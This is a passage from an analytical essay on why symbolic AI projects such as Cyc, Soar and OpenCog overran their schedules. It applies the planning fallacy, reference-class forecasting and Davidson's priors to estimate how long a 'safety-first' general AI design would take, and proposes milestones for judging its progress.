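Vague goals might also explain the delays. If so, teams with clear tests should finish their projects, or at least find out that they are failing. The verified kernel and the simulated pilots fit this prediction. Cyc doesn't fit it well, because the team moved away from its goal of covering a one-volume encyclopedia even though the number of articles was definite. MIRI's 2001 list of milestones also included clear tests, but nobody built an AI that passed them. Clear tests also tend to be easier to write for easier jobs, so they may be only part of the reason a project finishes.

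Poor testing has made it hard to learn from mistakes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found papers from the early 1990s to 2017 calling for better experiments, and considered poor testing the field's most pressing problem. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 architectures that keep records of their own reasoning. Only about 17% had a published test comparing performance with and without that ability.

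The few tests of whether a part helped were informative. The CARINA architecture recommended valid learning resources 98% of the time with its memory records and 71% without them. In ACT-R, a similar addition generally worsened performance on one problem-solving task but improved it when the researchers randomised the problems or made them smaller. Without such tests, a team can spend years improving a part that doesn't help.

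Comparing a system with and without one of its parts isn't always possible. If a system can learn only by studying records of its own reasoning, removing the records stops it from learning at all. OpenCog's designers would have the same difficulty if several of its parts were useful only together.

A vague target can explain why a project continues for years without anyone declaring success or failure, but not why Cyc failed to read or why Soar lacks common sense.

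### Or was it simply hard science?

Basic research often takes decades, and nobody can schedule a discovery. If these projects were basic science, they should have produced lasting knowledge that other researchers could build on, even without a finished product. ACT-R's memory equations and MIRI's theorems meet this standard, and the Common Model of Cognition meets it to some extent.

Much of the field has been worse at building on earlier work, so some of the time it lost was avoidable. Nolte and colleagues found that developers often drew directly on human psychology and overlooked earlier architectures, "repeatedly reinventing the wheel". Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that only about a third of their 84 architectures had publicly available code. Developers also rarely tested their systems on the same psychological experiments. The only task that several architectures shared was a puzzle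 about moving disks between rods, and they used different human data for it.

Language models are further evidence against this explanation for Cyc. Reading was hard, but neural networks learned to do it while Cyc was still running. *The New Associationism* (2026), a philosophy paper on the success of neural networks, says that their opponents "seemed to have backed the wrong horse".

The evidence favours Sutton's explanation for Cyc and probably for much of OpenCog. The difficulty of the science is a better explanation for MIRI. It may also apply to future safety-first projects, because nobody has yet built a general intelligence that people can understand in detail, whether from rules or from neural networks. Lack of money is the weakest of the four as a general explanation.

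### The architectures few people remember

Cyc, Soar and ACT-R are famous partly because they lasted. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found 195 architectures in 17 surveys, catalogues and search results. A small group, including Soar and ACT-R, appeared in most of these sources, while the rest had only brief entries in online catalogues. The true total is unknown, but Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimate it at around 300, with at least a third still active.

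The survey covers 84 of the 300 projects, chosen because they had working software, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed papers, though these conditions were relaxed for some of the newest. It lists 49 of the 84, or 58%, as active. If 100 of the 300 were active, the survival rate was about 33% for the whole field and about 24% for the 216 left out. Looking only at the well-documented projects would then make the field's survival rate seem about 1.75 times as high as it was. The difference would be smaller if more than a third of the 300 were active.

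Choosing long-running projects creates another bias, since it leaves out those that finished quickly. This matters little for estimating how long general intelligence takes, because no cognitive architecture has achieved it. It matters more for limited goals. An architecture called RCS, for example, controlled cranes and an automated stamp distribution centre for the US Postal Service. Someone who knew only about Cyc and Soar might wrongly conclude that such systems are never ready for ordinary work.

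Newer figures are harder to find. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) gives a total of more than 300, but takes it from earlier publications. Fitzgerald and colleagues have a more recent count, but of a different group, AGI projects of every kind. They found that 57 (81%) of the 70 projects active in 2017 were still active in 2020, and that another 15 had started by then.

Even this survival rate is probably too high. A 2017 survey listed 45 projects, and 33 of them, or 73%, were still active in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues added roughly 25 more by searching again three years later, when projects that had disappeared were harder to find, and 24 of these were still active.

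If projects kept disappearing at the rate of the original 45, half would be gone in less than seven years and only about 1 in 80 would last as long as Cyc. Established projects are probably less likely to disappear than new ones, so the real chance of lasting that long is likely to be higher. Still, a new team's project will probably be much shorter-lived than the famous ones.

### Staying alive and making progress

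Committed leaders helped the oldest projects last. Marcus writes in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that Lenat spent the last 40 years of his life launching and directing Cyc. Anderson has also worked on ACT-R for decades, as Laird has on Soar. Military research agencies supported both projects for much of that time, and Cyc found new customers whenever it lost old ones.

Outside users may also help a project last. Many researchers beyond the original teams use Soar and ACT-R, whose code is public. Nolte and colleagues found that architectures with public code had run for an average of 21.4 years, compared with about 8.9 years for those without it. But they counted code changes as activity, so public code could itself make a project appear to last longer. Many older projects also ended before researchers routinely put code online. Cyc has lasted more than 40 years while keeping most of its software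 private.

A project can have these advantages without getting closer to its goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active even if its updates showed no progress towards AGI, because the real work might be private. Under their rules, a project that had disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020.

Soar, Cyc and MIRI have all survived. Soar has also improved on several of Newell's criteria, while Cyc has not learned to read and MIRI survived by giving up its original work. A project's survival shows that it found enough money and people to continue, but judging its progress requires comparing what the system can do now with what it could do ten years earlier.

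## Estimating how long a safety-first design would take

Suppose a team of 50 people proposes to build a general AI from parts they can understand and check, and expects to finish in ten years. Their plan divides the work into components and allows some spare time for each. A government deciding whether to fund the team, or to hold back other AI projects until the team finishes, needs to know how reliable the ten-year estimate is.

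### The planning fallacy

Most people estimate how long a job will take by thinking through its steps. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explained why such estimates tend to be too short, a bias they called the planning fallacy. Builders finish on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. Each setback is unlikely, but if ten are possible and each has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%. Kahneman and Tversky doubted that adding a margin for delay would fix this, because people keep the new estimate too close to their first one. They recommended asking how long similar projects have usually taken.

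In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average, the students expected to take 34 days and took 56. Fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted for the case where everything went as badly as it could. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later. If two semesters is about 240 days, counting those four as finishing on the last day would raise the average time taken to 75 days, which would still be too low.

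The students' estimates were still useful, because those who expected to take longer generally did. A team's plan may likewise be a fair guide to which components will take longest, even if the total is much too short. In a later experiment, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with their predictions. But people who plan to build a general AI that humans can understand have no experience of finishing one to draw on.

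### What happens to ordinary software projects

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference-class forecasting, a way to put Kahneman and Tversky's advice into practice. The forecaster picks a set of similar past projects, called the reference class, finds out how far they overran and adjusts the new estimate to match. According to figures from Flyvbjerg's work cited in *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), planners must add 40% to a rail budget to have an even chance of staying within it, and 68% to have a 90% chance.

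Software projects are closer to AI, and their typical overruns are surprisingly small. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that 1,355 government IT projects took 24% longer than expected on average. The danger comes from a minority that go badly wrong. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier) found that one project in six overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%.

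A larger study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), had cost figures for 4,677 projects. The median project cost what was estimated, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate because a few extreme overruns pulled the average up. One project budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. The *Author's clarification* (2023) reports that 495 projects, or about 11%, cost more than double their estimates. The study leaves out cancelled projects, so the real record is probably worse.

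Flyvbjerg and colleagues think these disasters happen because the parts of a system depend on one another. They simulated 5,000 projects, each with 300 components. About half the components had no links to others, but one had links to 75. In each run, a single component went over budget and passed the overrun on to everything linked to it. This was enough to produce many small overruns and a few enormous ones. A general AI could easily have the same problem. OpenCog's designers, for example, wanted their components to rely on one another. A safety-first design might avoid some of the problem if its modules really are separate.

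Researchers disagree about whether optimism is the main cause of overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found mixed evidence, including some cases of pessimism. Several critics blame complexity and unforeseeable events. For someone estimating a schedule, the cause matters less than whether it will affect the new project too.

### Multiplying by past overruns

The simplest correction is to multiply the ten years by the amount that earlier projects overran.

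| Earlier project | Actual time or effort compared with the plan | Ten-year plan becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average government IT project | 1.24 times | 12 years |
| Worst sixth of IT projects | About 1.7 times | 17 years |
| Hyperon, up to its first public release | At least 2.5 times | At least 25 years |
| Cyc, by calendar time | At least 5 times | At least 50 years |
| Cyc, by effort | At least 13 times | At least 130 years with the same staff |

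Goertzel's longer estimate for Hyperon in 2020 was two years, but the first public release came in November 2025. It was only an alpha, so the full rewrite will take longer. The curve that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to late IT projects implies that about one in seven projects more than 8% late took over 2.5 times as long as planned, so Hyperon's delay was bad but not extraordinary.

Cyc overran its estimates by much more than ordinary projects do. Its 1985 plan allowed eight years, and 41 years later Cyc still couldn't learn by reading. It had used about 2,000 person-years, while Lenat's team had estimated 150. By the fitted cost curve, only about one IT project in a hundred costs more than 13 times its estimate. Building common sense is probably a different kind of job from installing a payroll system, though Cyc may just have been very unlucky.

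The factor of 13 compares Cyc's effort with an estimate of 150 person-years that left out the researchers' work. Cyc's effort was a little under six times the later estimate of 350 person-years. Some of that effort served customers more than the original goal, but Cyc never reached that goal, so reaching it would take more effort than was spent. Six is a fairer starting point for a team whose plan includes the research, while a team whose plan leaves it out should expect something like 13.

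### Following the forecasts

Slippage gives another estimate. If a project is first expected to take H years and its completion date slips by s years for every year of work, then by the earlier formula it will take H/(1 − s) years.

OpenCog's forecast dates slipped by about a year for every year that passed, a slope of 1. Goertzel put human-level AI about ten years away in 2007, and at most ten years away in both 2011 and 2014. The date for OpenCog's first convincing demonstration also slipped five years in five years, from 2020 to 2025, and 2025 passed without one. In June 2026 he gave 2029 as the most likely date for human-level AI, but by then he was forecasting it from any developer, so this date is weak evidence about OpenCog. If it did belong to the same series, the forecast would have slipped only five years in the twelve since 2014, and a ten-year plan with that slope would take 17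 years.

Cyc's slope has the same weakness, because the event that Lenat and his colleagues were forecasting kept changing.

| Forecasts compared | Change in the date | Slope | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 and 1990 | 1993 to 1995 | 0.4 | From entering an encyclopedia to being ready to learn by reading |
| 1990 and 1995 | 1995 to about 2005 | 2 | From being ready to learn to a hope of language understanding and machine learning |
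| 1995 and 2001 | About 2005 to about 2011 | 1 | From understanding language to knowing everything humanity knows |
| 1985 and 2001 | 1993 to about 2011 | 1.1 | All of the above |

The middle comparison, which starts from the 1990 forecast by Lenat and colleagues, comes closest to measuring the same event twice. If the ten-year plan slipped at the rate found in that comparison, the team would expect, after five years of work, to need another 15. At the slope of 0.4, the project would finish in about 17 years, but that figure comes from comparing two different goals. Later reports referred to yet another event. After 31 years of the project, MIT Technology Review announced that Cyc was "finally ready to go to work", meaning work for paying customers.

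A slope of 1 means that several years of work have not brought the forecast completion date any closer, so there is no more reason to trust the latest date than the first. A project with a slope of 1 can still finish, as the James Webb telescope did.

The new team has made only one forecast, which is too few to calculate a slope. It could fix this by publishing a new completion date every year for exactly the same goal. If the date slipped by one year over the first three years, the slope would be one third and the whole project would take 15 years.

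### Counting years without a success

The calculations so far assume that the project eventually finishes. A third method estimates how likely that is from the years that similar projects went without finishing.

By the end of 2026 Cyc had run for 42 years, Soar for 44, ACT-R and its predecessors for 50 and OpenCog for 18. That is about 154 project-years without a general intelligence or a completed theory of one. If each project had a constant chance p of finishing in any year, the chance of no success in all that time would be (1 − p)^154. This falls below 5% once p is above about 1.9%, so 1.9% is the 95% upper bound on p. At that rate, a new project would have an 18% chance of finishing within ten years and a 32% chance within twenty.

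The answer depends heavily on what one counts.

| Years counted | Total | Upper bound per year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 84 architectures in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey | About 1,260 | 0.2% | 2% | 5% |
| Cyc, Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog | 154 | 1.9% | 18% | 32% |
| Cyc and OpenCog, which had target dates | 60 | 4.9% | 39% | 63% |
| Calendar years since ACT began in 1976 | 50 | 5.8% | 45% | 70% |

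Each row can be defended. Most of the 84 architectures never aimed at general intelligence, so it is unfair to count their years as failed attempts. Soar and ACT-R had no defined end point, which is a reason to leave them out too. That leaves only Cyc and OpenCog, and with less evidence the upper bound rises. A short record therefore looks more hopeful than a long one, but only because it rules out less. The last row treats the projects as a single attempt, on the grounds that they all had to wait for the same computers and ideas.

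These percentages are upper bounds, not best guesses. With an upper bound of 63%, the true chance could still be zero, as it would be if the method can't work.

The way people choose the projects can also bias the result. Suppose 100 projects each have a 5% chance of finishing in any given year. After 40 years, about 87 will have finished and 13 will still be running. A historian interested in long-running projects picks four of the 13, adds up 160 project-years without a completion, and concludes that the yearly chance is below 2%, when it is actually 5%. The calculation is valid only if the historian picks the projects without knowing how they turned out, but Cyc and Soar are well known partly because they are still going.

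No project has achieved general intelligence, so no successes have been overlooked, and counting the many forgotten projects would only add more years of failure. The bias is more likely to distort estimates for smaller goals.

### Symbolic AI, verified software or science in general

Symbolic AI projects are the obvious reference class if people will design most of the system's parts and write most of its knowledge. They fit less well if language models supply the knowledge, which wasn't possible for most of the history of Cyc and Soar.

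Verified software is a better comparison if the team can write down exactly what the finished system must do. At seL4's rate, the team could prove about 220,000 lines of code correct in its 500 person-years, and AI would now make the proofs much faster. This comparison applies to verifying a sandbox around an AI, but it won't apply to building a general AI until somebody has written a specification for one.

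Ambitious science is a much broader class. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used it to estimate when anybody would develop AGI. He began with the mathematician Laplace's rule for events with no known cause, which gives the next attempt a 1/(N + 2) chance of success after N attempts have all failed. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036.

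Davidson rejected this answer because the rule gives a chance of one half before any attempts. In 1956, that would have meant even odds of AGI within a year. He replaced the half with a smaller starting chance, 1/X. After N failures the yearly chance becomes 1/(X + N), and the chance of success within the next n years is:

n / (X + N + n − 1)

Davidson thought X should be between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central figure. He relied most on technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, and then adjusted for having listed only successes. He also considered mathematical conjectures, which have historically had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He found these the least relevant to AGI, but they may be more relevant to a design like MIRI's that depends on theorems nobody has proved.

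His formula can be applied to hand-built general AI by counting each of the 50 years since 1976 as a failure. If X is 300, the chance of success is about 3% within ten years and 5% within twenty. If X is 100, the chances are about 6% and 12%.

The 50 years of failure only lower the central estimate of the chance of success within twenty years from 6% to 5%. Under Laplace's rule, they would lower it from 95% to 28%. The history of Cyc and Soar should therefore change the mind of someone who expected quick success much more than that of someone who always expected the work to take centuries.

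The estimate depends mostly on the starting chance, and Davidson says his choice of it is subjective. One reader, in a comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, went further and called the idea of a "first trial" meaningless. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains that the model also treats the chance of success in each year as constant, though unknown. A constant chance is hard to believe in a field whose computers have improved so much. When Davidson counted increases in computing power instead of years, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%. If Sutton is right that hand-built systems gain less from extra computing power, a safety-first team should not expect the same increase.

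### The case that no class fits

Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts are "essentially unique", such as a forecast of when a cure for leukaemia will be found. A forecast of when a safe general AI will be built may be another. The older symbolic projects lacked today's tools, the verified programs had specifications, and Davidson's class is so broad that its members have little in common. Cantarelli and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty, because projects in a broad class are too different to compare and a narrow class has too few projects for useful statistics.

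This is a strong objection to treating any of the percentages above as a measurement. But it doesn't support the team's ten-year estimate, because anyone who rejects every reference class is left with the kind of estimate that Kahneman and Tversky showed to be biased.

They suggested comparing overruns instead of total times, since unrealistic planning has similar causes in very different projects. Nuclear fusion plants also have no completed examples to compare with, and Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to compare them with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. On this reasoning, Cyc and Hyperon are useful examples of how far a new AI architecture can overrun, even for a team whose design has little in common with either.

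An estimator can also combine classes. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 25% chance that the work will resemble verified software, and guesses that it would then have an 80% chance of finishing within twenty years. Otherwise, the funder thinks it will resemble ambitious science and have a 5% chance. The overall chance is 24%. If the chance of resembling verified software were 50%, the overall chance would be 43%. In both cases, most of the chance of finishing comes from the possibility that somebody can specify the system, so that is the question most worth investigating before the team starts to build.

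### Time needed and time available

In 2017, Yudkowsky argued for a more limited claim, that a careful AI project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer than a reckless one, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one would take at least three, and if it takes 10, at least 12. "Careful" here means having a better than 25% chance of success, which is a low standard for a technology that might kill everyone.

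He compared the extra work to writing software for space missions, where NASA produced almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. He was addressing people who doubted that safety would cause significant delay, which helps explain his low minimum. A commenter on the page imagines an experienced software manager doubting that 1.5 times as long would be enough.

He assumed that both projects could use the same ideas, discoveries and computing power, so he was estimating only the extra time needed to make a given kind of AI safe, not the time needed to build a new kind from scratch. That assumption fits LawZero, which plans to keep neural networks. A team that starts with a new architecture gives up many of the discoveries behind today's AI and also has to make its own method work. If that takes 25 years, two more years for safety will add little to the total.

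Forecasts of AGI leave much less time than that. Bengio's extrapolation gave 2028 to 2030, the median forecast of MIRI's researchers was about 2032, and OpenAI's president believes his company has already reached AGI. A ten-year plan that began in 2027 would end in 2039 even if it were delayed only as much as the average government IT project. The safety-first design would be ready in time only if these forecasts were badly wrong or governments held the faster projects back.

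*A Narrow Path* proposes a twenty-year pause, which would allow the team to take twice as long as planned. That is enough time to absorb the average overrun in the worst sixth of IT projects, but not Hyperon's overrun. The decade or so that Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose would leave almost no room for delay.

A pause might also collapse early. At the upper bound for the four symbolic projects, a new project would have a 32% chance of finishing within twenty years. If the pause had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of finishing before it collapsed or expired would drop to 25%. At the upper bound for Cyc and OpenCog alone, the chance would drop from 63% to 50%. The 25% and 50% figures are still upper bounds, based on the projects' record and the assumptions already described.

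### Milestones that should change the estimate

Early results could improve these estimates considerably, but only if the team chooses the right results to aim for. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of experts at a 2009 AGI conference, who strongly disagreed about when key milestones would be reached and even in what order. So a team that reaches an impressive milestone may still know little about how much work remains.

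The most informative tests are those that a project would probably fail if it were not on course. Suppose 10% of plans like this one are on course. If 80% of those plans and 20% of the others would pass a test, passing it raises the chance that this plan is on course to 31%, and failing it lowers the chance to 3%. A polished demonstration is weaker evidence. If 80% of the plans that are on course and 60% of the others could produce one, it raises the chance only to 13%.

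The histories of the earlier projects suggest five tests for the ten-year plan. The years are rough guesses.

| By the end of | Milestone | What missing it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | Outside experts accept a written safety specification for one real use | The project does not yet resemble verified software |
| Year 3 | The completion date has slipped by no more than a year, with the same goal | The work will take more than 15 years at the present rate |
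| Year 4 | New tasks take half as much labour as they did a year earlier | People are still supplying most of the knowledge, as they did for Cyc |
| Year 6 | The system learns an unfamiliar subject from text without people correcting each entry | The project has stalled where Cyc did |
| Year 7 | The team has kept the same core design for three years | Earlier proofs and forecasts may no longer apply |

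The labour test is a version of one that Lenat's team proposed in 1985. Lenat's 1995 report did not include the results of that earlier test. A funder could prevent such a gap by having outsiders take the measurements and publish them every year, even if the team no longer thinks they are the right things to measure.

If the team replaces its core design, it should make a new forecast from that date and keep the old one on the chart. Suppose a team that first forecast ten years replaced its design in year six, as Cyc's did, and then expected to need another ten years. Its finish date would have slipped by six years, however much better the new design was.
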